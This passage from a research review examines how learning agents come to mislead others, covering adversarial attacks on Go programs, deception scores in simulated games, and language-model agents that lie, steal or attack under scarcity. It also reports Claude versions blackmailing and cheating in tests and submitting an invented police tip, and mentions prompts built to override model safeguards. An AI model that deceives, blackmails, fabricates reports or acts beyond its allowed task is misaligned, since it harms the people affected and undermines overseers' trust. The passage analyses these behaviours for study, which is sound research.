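On this evidence, "deceived" is too strong a word for the runner. It failed on unfamiliar input, much as a program that recognises photographs can fail on a picture altered to cause an error. The victim that tackled the kneeling wrestler more plausibly had a false belief, because charging makes sense against an opponent expected to stand and resist.

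Go provides a clearer case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program, at superhuman settings. The adversaries are poor players that amateurs can beat. Their best-known trick leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's stones. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is, fails to protect it, and loses all of it at once.

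All the stones are visible here too, so KataGo's mistake is about what follows from the position. But a Go program chooses its moves by estimating who is winning, so we can identify the false proposition, that the ring is safe. KataGo plays as though this were true and would play differently if it evaluated the ring correctly, so it has a false belief in the behavioural sense. The false belief is not accidental, because training kept the adversary's moves for producing the error, and the researchers had set out to find such errors.

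### Can a victim learn to resist?

One remedy is to let the victim practise against the adversary. *Adversarial Policies* reports that this cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87% to about 10%. However, a victim that practised only against the adversary forgot how to play against normal opponents. Practising against both reduced this problem, but normal opponents still beat the victim in 57% of games, up from 48% before the practice.

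Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original had, but by a different method, lying flat and tripping the runner. Tripping works even on a runner that interprets its opponent correctly, so the retraining may have removed the confusion but left a more ordinary weakness.

Go programs did not improve even this much. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had introduced one of them in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions with rings. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken, and it then won 92% of games. Another adversary learned a trick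 without a ring, which induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched a moderate amount before each move.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final program could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games against it. The defence did make attacks harder, since this adversary won only 4% of games when the program searched eight times as much. The adversary from the last round, however, still won 42% of games when the program searched far more than that.

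The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a network design called a vision transformer. An adapted adversary beat the new program in 78% of games.

Nearly all the successful attacks used some version of the ring. People find the versions about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn each one almost from scratch, because the retrained programs had overfitted to the attacks they were trained against.

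Tseng and colleagues varied opponent fit directly by changing what their victims trained on, but their explanation for the weakness is still an inference. Changing the network did not remove it, so they suspect self-play, which may never lead a program to explore rings. To confirm this, someone would need to train a strong Go program by another method and find that it handles rings correctly.

They also found that defending against an unchanging attack takes little computation. In the nine alternating rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. A forager that is merely hungry resembles an unchanging attack, because it won't change its walk when its opponent stops following. The opponent could therefore probably correct its expectations by training on some hungry days, as in the hidden-hunger model. If the forager has learned to make the detour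 and is still learning, its opponent is more like a Go program facing a newly trained adversary.

Other researchers try to prevent overfitting by giving agents a variety of opponents from the start. In league training, an agent plays against a pool of other learning agents. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the trainer keeps a collection of policies, repeatedly trains a new policy to do well against a mixture of them, and adds it to the collection. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a comparison of such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. An agent trained only in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all of the agents trained against other learners. But after both learning algorithms and people had attacked the agents, the researchers who ran the comparison concluded that even with these methods, it is still hard to train an agent nobody can exploit.

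*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proposes building the collection more selectively, by adding the policies that would leave it least exploitable as a whole. The method reached lower exploitability in fewer rounds than earlier versions of PSRO. Exploitability measures how much an agent could lose to its worst possible opponent, whatever the reason for the loss, so lower exploitability does not mean that the agent forms fewer false beliefs.

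Some defences also require knowing who the attacker is. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a retraining method called PATROL worked well with one victim and one adversary whose interests were completely opposed, provided the defender knew the adversary in advance. A defender would not know in advance which agent will mislead by accident, and that agent's interests may conflict only partly with the victim's.

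None of this separates the variety of an agent's training partners from the amount of its training. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase one another, has a design that could, because it compares three ways of choosing training opponents while giving each role the same amount of experience. If observers trained this way watched the same hungry forager, differences in their errors would be due to their training partners, not the length of their training.

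### A seller who takes choices at face value

An opponent may also misread others because its model of them is too simple. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a simulated buyer and seller. An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one and eats it, earning the value it places on that fruit minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and knows the distances, but not what the buyer likes. It then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

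The agents differ in how many layers of reasoning they use. The simplest buyer chooses whatever is best at the moment. The simplest seller assumes that it faces such a buyer and infers the buyer's tastes from its choice. A more sophisticated buyer predicts how this seller will interpret each choice, and a more sophisticated seller expects the buyer to make that prediction.

Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9 and the apple at 1, and the orange is 8 steps away and the apple 2. Choices in the study were partly random, but for simplicity, assume each agent always does what it thinks best. The simplest buyer walks to the orange and gains 9 − 8 = 1. The seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 8 to this buyer and charges 8 for it. The buyer buys it and gains another 1, for a total of 2.

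If the buyer walks to the apple instead, it gets 1 − 2 = −1. The seller concludes only that the apple is worth between 2 and 10. If all values in that range are equally likely, a price of m sells the apple with probability (10 − m)/8, and the expected income m(10 − m)/8 is highest at m = 5. Both fruits then cost 5, and the buyer gets the orange for a gain of 4. Its total is 3, so the misleading choice earned it an extra 1.

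The sophisticated buyers in the simulation behaved in much this way, choosing a very close fruit almost regardless of their tastes. Their first choice therefore revealed less about their tastes, which Alon and colleagues measured as a fall in the mutual information between the two. Sophisticated sellers responded by ignoring the choice if the buyer took an apple only one step away. They treated a long walk to an apple as a strong sign that the buyer liked apples, because a bluffing buyer would have taken the nearby orange. A still more sophisticated buyer could do little to mislead such a seller.

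Alon and colleagues rewarded the buyers only for fruit, minus distance and price. Distortion and scepticism still emerged, which is notable because some earlier researchers had built concealment into the reward. The distortion was not accidental, though, because the buyer chooses the apple after predicting the seller's mistake. To apply the test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, we ask what the buyer would do if prices of 5 were guaranteed. It would walk to the orange and get 1 + 4 = 5 instead of 3, so its reason for choosing the apple was to lower the price, as in the planned feint.

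Alon and colleagues varied opponent fit by pairing buyers with sellers of different reasoning depths. The simplest seller has a perfect model of the simplest buyer but a wrong model of the bluffing one, so the same seller can be well fitted or underfitted depending on which buyer it meets. However, each pair interacted only once, and the experimenters set the agents' reasoning depths, so the study cannot show whether a seller with more training would have become suspicious by itself.

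### When suspicion creates the false belief

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, found that replacing shallow reasoning with deeper reasoning can make matters worse. They simulated a 12-round bargaining game in which a sender offers a receiver a share of some money each round. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if it refuses, neither gets anything.

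The simplest senders have no model of the receiver. Some make random offers, while others start by offering nothing, then offer more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. A receiver with a simple model soon recognises the second type and refuses its offers until they improve. The same receiver accepts any adequate offer from a random sender, because refusing would not change later offers.

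A cunning sender can exploit this by opening with an offer between 10% and 40%. The offer looks random, and the receiver gives up on bargaining. The sender then makes the smallest offers the receiver will accept.

A more sophisticated receiver expects this trick and can counter it by pretending to be harder to please. But it models only cunning senders and truly random ones. When a simple sender starts by offering nothing, the receiver concludes that the sender is random, because a cunning sender trying to look random would have offered more. It then accepts one poor offer after another, although a few refusals would have led the sender to offer more.

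This is the clearest case of accidental misleading in these experiments. The sender follows a fixed rule and has no model of the receiver. It benefits from the receiver's mistake, but it doesn't learn, so the benefit cannot explain its behavior. The mistake comes from the receiver's model. Alon and colleagues varied that model directly, and a less sophisticated receiver identified the same sender correctly.

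The false belief also persists because the receiver never tests it. Only a refusal would show that the sender responds to refusals, and the receiver expects to gain nothing by refusing. The donors that Catteeuw and Manderick trained in the Sidney game may have been stuck in a similar way. More rounds would not help a receiver that never tries anything else, unless it could detect that its model was failing, as an agent can with the anomaly detector in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024).

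Despite its deep reasoning, this receiver is underfitted in one sense, because its model leaves out the sender it is facing. No amount of evidence can therefore lead it to the right answer. Adding the simple sender to the possibilities it considers might help more than another layer of reasoning. The sophisticated receiver was also slower than the simpler one to recognise a sender that really was random, taking an average of five rounds rather than two.

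Scepticism had a similar effect in a quite different model, in which agents exchange arguments. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) reports that strongly sceptical agents were "prone to unintended deception". This could happen, for example, when an agent rejects a true statement and is left believing something false.

Receivers that trust too much are easier to deceive. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), language-model agents dealt with customers who started with low, medium or high trust. Among the 11 models that lied most readily without instructions to do so, the rate of lying stayed near 38% at every level of trust, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% at low trust to 58% at high trust. Multiplying these figures suggests that successful lies roughly tripled, from about 7% to 22% of the relevant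 rounds. The experiment shows that changing only the receiver can change how often deception works, although it measured lies rather than accidental deception.

### A team that grew deceptive without a reward for it

In the bargaining game, the experimenters could compare the receiver's belief with the sender's actual type. Other researchers score how deceptive an agent's behaviour is by calculating what an imagined observer would conclude from it. These scores can rise for reasons largely unrelated to whether anyone is deceived.

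Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a game called Rescue the General. In its main version, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must work together to drag him to the edge of the map. One red soldier must find him and shoot him. One green soldier earns points by cutting down trees, whatever happens to the general. Blue and green soldiers cannot see which team anyone else is on, so they have to infer it from behaviour.

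The score for deception measures how an action would change an observer's belief about the actor's team. It is −log ρ, where

ρ = (chance that the actor's true team would take this action) / (average chance over all teams, weighted by the observer's current beliefs)

Suppose an observer thinks a soldier is equally likely to be red, green or blue. In a certain position, red soldiers shoot 60% of the time, green ones 10% and blue ones 20%, for an average of 30%. If a red soldier shoots, ρ is 2, so the observer's belief that it is red doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, and the score is −0.69. If it instead walks towards the trees, which red soldiers do 10% of the time, green ones 60% and blue ones 20%, ρ is 1/3, so the belief falls to 1/9, and the score is 1.10.

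Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of four runs each. In one group, the red soldier received a bonus based on this score, and in the other, no one did. They recorded every team's score in both groups. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, although its role seems to call for deception. Green, which never received a bonus, started out honest and became more deceptive as training went on.

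Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red soldiers learned to pass as green, which made blue soldiers hostile to anyone who looked green, so green soldiers had to look like something else to survive. If so, green's behaviour was learned deception that no designer intended. But red learned to disguise itself only when it received the bonus, so this explanation fits only half of the runs. If green's score also rose in the other half, the rise there must have had another cause.

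The observer in the formula is an ideal reasoner, not one of the other players. It knows how each team behaves and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, whereas the soldiers did not explicitly reason this way. The agent being scored has to estimate what that observer has seen and would expect. A network learns to make these estimates during training, so a score can change because the estimates have changed.

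There is a further limit on what the score can mean. Suppose the red soldier in the example does something else in the remaining 30% of cases, as green soldiers do in 30% and blue ones in 60%. Its average score is then

0.6 × (−0.69) + 0.1 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0.29 = −0.22

An average like this cannot be above zero if the observer knows how each team behaves and has the same information as the actor. Single actions may mislead such an observer, but actions reveal the actor's team on average. A positive average must therefore come from a gap between what the agent knows and what the observer thinks it knows, or from errors in the estimates. A soldier can exploit such a gap by shooting at the general when a nearby blue soldier doesn't know the general is there.

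Aitchison and colleagues have some evidence that the red team actually deceived blue. The average probability that blue soldiers gave to players' true teams was 0.617 against red soldiers trained with the bonus and 0.707 against those trained without it, but the uncertainty was about 0.08 either way, so the ranges overlap. The bonus also improved red's score in the game from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where red loses 10 points if the general is rescued. This suggests that deception was useful to red, and that red failed to learn it without the bonus because it was hard to discover.

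Aitchison and colleagues give green's score but no comparable figure for what other players believed. They did not vary how well blue soldiers could read others, so any role that blue's fit played is an inference.

### An agent that looked deceptive because it was lost

Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found a plainer case of a misleading score. They wanted agents to reach one of several possible destinations while keeping an observer unsure which one it was. Their simulated observer compares the agent's path with the best route to each destination, and assigns a lower probability to a destination the more the path exceeds the best route there.

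One agent used an existing method, the ambiguity model. It first learned the direct route to each destination, then combined what it had learned to choose moves that left its destination ambiguous. But ambiguous paths go through places off the direct routes, which the agent had hardly visited in training, so it often wandered there, making moves that neither hid its destination nor brought it closer. Lewis and Miller's own method let the agent practise on ambiguous paths from the start.

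In a setting where agents could move at any speed and in any direction, the poorly trained agent seemed the most deceptive of all towards the end of its path, because the observer gave a low probability to its real destination. Lewis and Miller explain that the average included cases in which the agent never arrived, so the apparent deception was a failure to learn. One could add that the observer was right in those cases to give the destination a low probability, since the agent never reached it.

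They found the same thing when they loosened the rule that kept their own agent moving towards its goal. The agent drifted between destinations without reaching any, and its score for deception looked excellent.

In a more practical test, the agent had to deliver an asset while a pirate, using the same kind of observer, headed for wherever it thought the agent was going. On a grid, the pirate caught the poorly trained agent in 79.5% of trials, an honest agent that went straight to its goal in 64.5%, and Lewis and Miller's agent in 54.0%. Wandering confuses the pirate but also gives it plenty of time to recover.

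In this study, the observed agent rather than the observer had learned too little. Lewis and Miller kept the observer's model fixed and assumed that the observer did not suspect deception, so they did not vary opponent fit. Pittaras's measure of betrayal had a similar weakness, since it also counted agents that had not yet learned to send useful messages as traitors. A hungry forager that wandered widely for food would also score highly on such measures, although it would have nothing to hide.

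### Agents rewarded for defeating a predictor

Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, set out to produce what the green soldier seemed to learn unprompted. After each episode, they trained a simple predictor on part of the agent's behaviour and tested how often it could predict the rest. The agent's reward at the end of the episode was

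[(1 − λ)R + λ(1 − 2A)] × (H − T)

where R is 1 for success and −1 for failure, A is the predictor's accuracy, H is the longest an episode can last and T is when it ended. The weight λ sets how much it matters to be unpredictable. With λ at 0.5, a success that the predictor gets right 90% of the time earns 0.1 for each remaining time step, while an equally quick success that it gets right 30% of the time earns 0.7.

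In one game, a minnow has to cross an arena past a shark. A minnow trained without the penalty took a fairly direct route. With λ at 0.5, it moved briefly towards the shark, then curved away and slipped past. Minnows trained at this setting often succeeded and were hard to predict, while higher values of λ tended to produce erratic behaviour that often failed. In a grid game with an opponent that placed obstacles, the best balance between success and unpredictability came at λ = 0.8.

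Shymanski and colleagues checked that the agents were not just moving at random. They added noise to an ordinary agent until its actions were as variable as those of the minnow trained with λ at 0.5, but the noisy agent was still easier to predict than the minnow. This control would also have been useful in the other studies, because it distinguishes structured behaviour from randomness.

Low accuracy does not distinguish deception from ignorance. A predictor with low accuracy may confidently expect the wrong move, which is a false belief, or it may simply have no idea which move to expect. The shark also did not use the predictor. It always turned towards the minnow's current position, so any advantage the minnow gained over the shark did not come from wrong predictions.

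The predictors were also underfitted on purpose. In the grid game, the predictor was a decision tree limited to three yes-or-no tests per prediction, so it could distinguish at most eight kinds of situation, although the agent observed 13 numbers. In the minnow game, the limit was seven tests. An agent can defeat such a predictor just by having a policy that takes more than a few tests to describe.

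Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that deeper or adaptive predictors could change the results a great deal, but they did not test any. They kept the depth fixed within each game, so the study did not vary opponent fit. A later experiment could easily vary it by showing the same minnow's behaviour to predictors of increasing depth. Errors that disappeared as the trees grew deeper would be due to the predictor's simplicity, while any that remained would mean the minnow had learned something that is hard for any observer to read.

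## Language-model agents when resources run short

Robots and game-playing agents mislead others by moving or flashing a light, so experimenters have to work out what an observer would conclude. An agent built on a language model, a program trained to predict text, can make claims in words, which experimenters can compare with the facts. At each step the agent receives a prompt, a written description of its situation, and replies with an action and often a message. Since 2025, several groups have put such agents in simulations where food, energy or a shared resource can run out. These simulations could show whether hunger makes agents misleading, but most of the researchers measured something else.

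### Food, power and the cost of thinking

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated an isolated town with two human characters and a robot servant. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled the humans, and one of five models controlled the robot. Each character started with 15 units of food, and no more would arrive. Each needed three one-unit meals a day and lost one health point for every missed meal. A character with no health points left died at the end of the day. Characters could give food away or steal it. The robot's prompt made avoiding death its top priority.

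Another language model read the logs and marked each act of wrongdoing. In three runs per model, it found deception only when DeepSeek-R1 controlled the robot, with two cases in total, or an average of 0.67 per run. These may not have been deliberate, because the marking scheme included accidents as well as attempts. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the models sometimes hallucinated about the food, so a robot could say something untrue by mistake.

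The robots had enough food but starved because they forgot to eat or chose not to. On average, they died after 1.3 to 3.3 days with 8 to 12 units of food left, although 15 units would have fed them properly for five days. In a later test, the simulation automatically fed starving characters from their own supplies, and the four models tested committed no recorded wrongdoing. The danger of starving may have caused the earlier deception, but there were only two cases of it, so the difference could easily be chance.

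Chen and colleagues also created a real shortage by giving the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other human 100. They collected ten first-day plans from each of three models. DeepSeek-R1's plans included 17 thefts and 3 deceptions, o4-mini's included 2 thefts, and DeepSeek-V3's included no wrongdoing. A plan to deceive is evidence of intent, but nobody has yet been told anything false. Deception became common, with 38 to 62 cases per model, only when they used prompts designed to override the models' safeguards, so those cases are better evidence about the prompts than about hunger.

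*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) varied the shortage more systematically. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, and each lost one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Each agent and the battery started with 10, 15 or 30 units, depending on the condition. An agent needed 12.5 units to survive, so in the scarcest condition all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the other conditions they started with enough.

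Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, with ten runs in each condition. Five of the models changed their use of the grid significantly as power became scarcer. Groups of Qwen-2.5-72B agents used it 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. Because they used the grid nearly two thirds as often even when power was plentiful, most of this behaviour can be explained without hunger.

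Taking power from the grid is theft rather than deception, and Mohammadi and Yavari did not count false statements. Their simulation is still well suited to studying deception, because agents could send messages but could not see how much power the others had left. When an agent's power fell below 5 units, its prompt included a warning that it was in a personal crisis. An agent that took no extra power would see this warning after 6 turns if it started with 10 units, after 11 turns if it started with 15, and never if it started with 30. Mohammadi and Yavari have published the logs of all 570 runs, so anyone could check, without running new simulations, whether agents misstated their power more often once the warning appeared.

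In *The Energy Society*, an agent uses up energy by generating text. The energy used is

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and S is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A reply of 1,000 tokens uses 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Five small models earned energy by answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. If several agents answered the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent without energy shut down until another agent donated some.

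Before each round of questions, every agent recommended an action to every other agent. When their goal was to maximise their own energy, agents more often recommended one question to several others while avoiding it themselves, so that the others would have to share the reward. They sometimes asked for donations too. The experimenters consider this self-serving, but they did not measure deception, and a small model may give bad advice because it reasons badly. Open sabotage was rare; only one model tried it, four times.

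The agents could see each other's energy levels, so an observer could allow for a neighbour's hunger, which the opponent in the berry field could not do. But because thinking uses energy, an agent that is running low has a reason to think less before it advises others. Hasty advice is more likely to be wrong, so the agent could still mislead them by accident. An experimenter could test this by comparing the advice that the same model gives at high and low energy.

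### Attacks that nobody concealed

Shortage can make agents more aggressive without making them deceptive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of foraging. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and agents that ran out died. Agents could share energy, send messages, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

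In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and none elsewhere on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

The attackers that Masumori and Ikegami quote were open about what they were doing. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The experimenters did not check the agents' messages for false claims, so the study cannot show whether shortage made the agents more or less honest. Attack rates are a poor substitute for that check, because an agent that can take food by force has less need to mislead anyone.

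### Declarations that agents did not keep

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) compared agents' words with their actions in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* Twenty agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, played a game of up to 40 turns. Each agent owned military blocks and two kinds of industrial block, polluting and green, and could attack only its neighbours in a network, about five on average. An attack succeeded if the attacker had more military blocks than its target. Both sides then lost as many military blocks as the target had, and the attacker could steal one industrial block for each military block it had left. An agent with no industrial blocks left was out of the game.

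The agents also shared a biosphere, which lost one unit per turn for every polluting block. Military blocks depleted it too if an agent had more of them than green blocks. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The experimenters led the agents to believe that green industry could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the decline. They call this gaslighting, a term they don't use here for anything the agents did to each other.

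In most runs, agents declared each turn whom, if anyone, they would attack on the next turn. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did. The declaration did not match the next action in 44% of cases when the prompt did not mention lying, and in 65% when it permitted lying. No version of the prompt prohibited lying. The table shows the kinds of mismatch, and the share of bluffs is what remains after subtracting the others.

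| Declaration and next action | Lying not mentioned | Lying permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 56% | 35% |
| Bluff: named a target but attacked nobody | 25–27% | 29–31% |
| Diversion: named one target and attacked another | 17% | 34% |
| Backstab: promised peace and then attacked | 0.4–2% | 0.4–2% |

Bhandary and colleagues conclude that deception emerged spontaneously and that agents preferred evasion to breaking a promise of peace. But the figure for backstabs is a share of all declarations, and agents can only break promises they have made. If only 4% of declarations had promised peace, for example, a backstab rate of 2% would mean agents broke half of those promises.

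### Lies or changed plans?

An agent may have a good reason to change its declared plan before the next turn. Suppose an agent with 8 military blocks sincerely threatens a neighbour that has 5, and the neighbour responds by building up to 9. The attack would now fail, so the agent drops it, and the experimenters count the threat as a bluff. Sincere threats may be especially likely to end this way, because a threat gives its target a reason to prepare. If another neighbour has meanwhile lost its defences, the agent may attack that one instead, which counts as a diversion.

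Bhandary and colleagues counted a mismatch between an agent's declaration and its action as deception, a definition other researchers have also used. This sensibly avoids inferring deception from a model's written reasoning, which may not show why it acted. But this definition cannot distinguish a lie from a change of mind. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for a mismatch, because each agent could see its own previous declaration.

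The study also included simpler agents that followed fixed rules. Each agent scored its neighbours as targets, chose the one that best fitted its preferences, and attacked with a fixed probability. Bhandary and colleagues searched for the rule-based runs that most resembled the language-model runs in their resources and attack rates. The best matches reproduced the overall course of the game, but not how the language models responded to different prompts. The rule-based agents cannot provide a baseline for honest changes of plan because they made no declarations.

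Suppose a rule-based agent honestly announces its preferred target every turn. It attacks with probability 0.74, and in 23% of its attacks it has come to prefer a different target since the announcement. It will then produce 26% bluffs and 0.74 × 0.23 = 17% diversions, almost exactly the pattern in the language-model runs without permission to lie. The two probabilities are invented to fit, so the example shows that an agent incapable of lying could produce these numbers, but not that the language models were honest. Bhandary and colleagues could calculate a real baseline from the rule-based runs they have already matched.

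Honest changes of plan explain the increase from 44% to 65% less convincingly. Nearly all of the increase came from diversions, which doubled, while the number of attacks per run rose by only about 9%. The game would have to become much less predictable for honest agents to change targets twice as often. More likely, permission led the agents to lie, in which case at least 21 of the 65 percentage points were due to the prompt. Without permission, the share of declarations that were lies could be anywhere from almost none to the full 44%. An experimenter could narrow this range by having each agent privately commit to a target when it makes its declaration, and counting the declaration as a lie only if it differs from the private target.

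Shortage also probably had little to do with the mismatches. The 44% and 65% figures come from runs that started with 6,000, 8,000 or 10,000 units of biosphere, because games often ended early when they started with less. The agents' polluting blocks initially used 20 × 5 = 100 units per turn, and at that rate even 6,000 units would outlast the game. Bhandary and colleagues later compared runs that started with 2,000 and 10,000 units, with lying permitted. The biosphere ran out in every run that started with 2,000 units and in none that started with 10,000, but the rate of mismatches stayed between 65% and 70%.

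Telling the agents how much biosphere was left did not change that rate much either, although the paper's introduction says that it reduced lying. In the runs with 2,000 units, telling them reduced attacks from 284 to 223 per run. One might expect the opposite from the Sugarscape attacks, but the two shortages are different. Here all the agents shared the biosphere, and none had a private energy level that could make it hungrier than its neighbours.

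Some runs came close to varying opponent fit by showing agents how often each neighbour had kept its word. This record should make an agent harder to mislead. It left the overall rate of mismatches about the same but reduced the already small number of backstabs. It also increased the share of the biosphere that survived, from 40% to 54% when the prompt did not mention lying. But Bhandary and colleagues did not measure whether agents with the record made fewer mistakes about their neighbours.

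Li and colleagues' study of simulated vending-machine businesses comes closest to measuring a link between shortage and false claims, but it counted false claims together with other misconduct.

### Competition without hunger

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, gave agents a strong reason to mislead but no resource that could run out. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, prices and limitations, while the client saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor, which saw the profiles and counted false claims.

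When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions. After a session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. The range then rose to 90–98%, and the share of contracts the models won rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

A profile does not change between the bid and the audit, so changed plans cannot explain these false claims. Ying and colleagues give two reasons to think that the claims were not honest mistakes either. When agents revised their instructions without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen3-Max in 60%. When asked to assess their own conduct, the agents also recognised all the deception that the auditor had found. This is good evidence of intent after the revision, but weaker evidence about the high rates before it. An agent may also recognise afterwards that a claim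 was false without having known so when it made the claim.

It is also unclear whether the agents needed deception to win. Ying and colleagues guided some agents towards honesty, and Gemini then won every contract. But Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, averaged more than five false claims per session with this guidance, compared with about 3.7 without it. The guidance reduced the share of turns that contained deception but did not make the bidders honest, so the experiment cannot show how well honest bidders would have done.

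If competition alone produces false claims in more than 90% of sessions, adding hunger can raise that figure only slightly. To measure the effect of hunger, an experimenter would have to count the false claims in each session, measure how far they are from the truth, or start with milder competition.

### Is a sentence in a prompt hunger?

In these simulations, a program tracks an agent's energy, and the agent learns its energy level by reading a sentence. This can still count as hunger if the number changes what the agent does, but the surrounding words may matter more than the number. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the Sugarscape prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, although its energy was the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in 50% of trials.

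Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's response as a sign that its original attacks reflected a survival instinct rather than an attempt to play a game well. They also report similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording. But the result equally shows that one sentence can override an energy level. The evidence may also be weak. All the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, a difference as large as five attacks against one would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

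Mohammadi and Yavari tested whether a sentence in an agent's prompt has more effect when it depends on a changing internal state, though they used guilt instead of hunger. Some agents had a guilt variable that rose when they used the forbidden grid and then faded, and the prompt said they felt guilty while it was high. Other agents had a permanent instruction saying that using the grid would make them feel guilty. Both versions also included a similar feeling of satisfaction after cooperating. When power was scarce, Qwen-2.5-72B used the grid 6.9 times per run with the changing variables and 20.8 times with the permanent instruction. But this was the only large advantage for the changing variables in six comparisons, and when power was plentiful, the permanent instruction worked better for both models tested.

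Some evidence suggests that a prompt can change a model's internal state as well as its instructions. According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity, which they labelled "desperation", in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose when the model was under pressure, and it made blackmail and cheating more likely. This makes it more plausible that a warning about low energy could act like hunger, but the finding did not involve such a warning or a measure of accidental deception.

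Another objection is that language models have read many stories in which starving people steal and lie, and may be continuing the story. Masumori and Ikegami largely agree about the origin of the behaviour. They suggest that models learn to reason about survival from human writing, which is full of such reasoning. Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for blackmail by Claude in tests, though it concerns stories about AI rather than starvation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

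A lie learned from a story can mislead a listener as well as any other, so the behaviour can still do harm, but the objection limits what we can predict from it. An agent that lies because its situation resembles a famine in a novel may behave quite differently when its computing budget is running out. Experimenters could check this by describing the same shortage once as starvation and once in accounting terms. *The Energy Society* acknowledges that different wording could change behaviour substantially.

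An untrue statement does not necessarily create a false belief. Neighbours who know that 65% of declarations are not carried out may pay little attention to them. In the sustainability game, agents survived more often when the prompt permitted lying (40% against 26% in games without the record of past honesty), which would be surprising if the lies had seriously misled most recipients. The client's choices in the bidding study are better evidence of belief, but a client may choose a bid for reasons unrelated to its false claims. Experimenters would have to measure listeners' beliefs directly to settle whether false statements misled them.

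Counting untrue statements can also miss accidental misleading. A starving agent in the Sugarscape simulation might, without saying anything, mislead a neighbour by wandering off in search of energy, like the forager in the berry field. None of these simulations measured this kind of misleading.

### A false tip outside the simulations

Evidence from outside simulations is scarce, and the most relevant recent incident is not a clear case of accidental deception. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which contained a police tip form.

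Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

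Anthropic called the action unintended, so the company did not aim to mislead the police. The model's aim is less clear. It may have treated the form as an exercise, but it invented a witness's memory, which is hard to call an innocent mistake. The tip seems to have misled nobody, since the police said it ended up as spam and never reached investigators. The incident involved neither hunger nor a poorly fitted opponent.

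## Tests that tell accident from intent, and what reduces accidental deception

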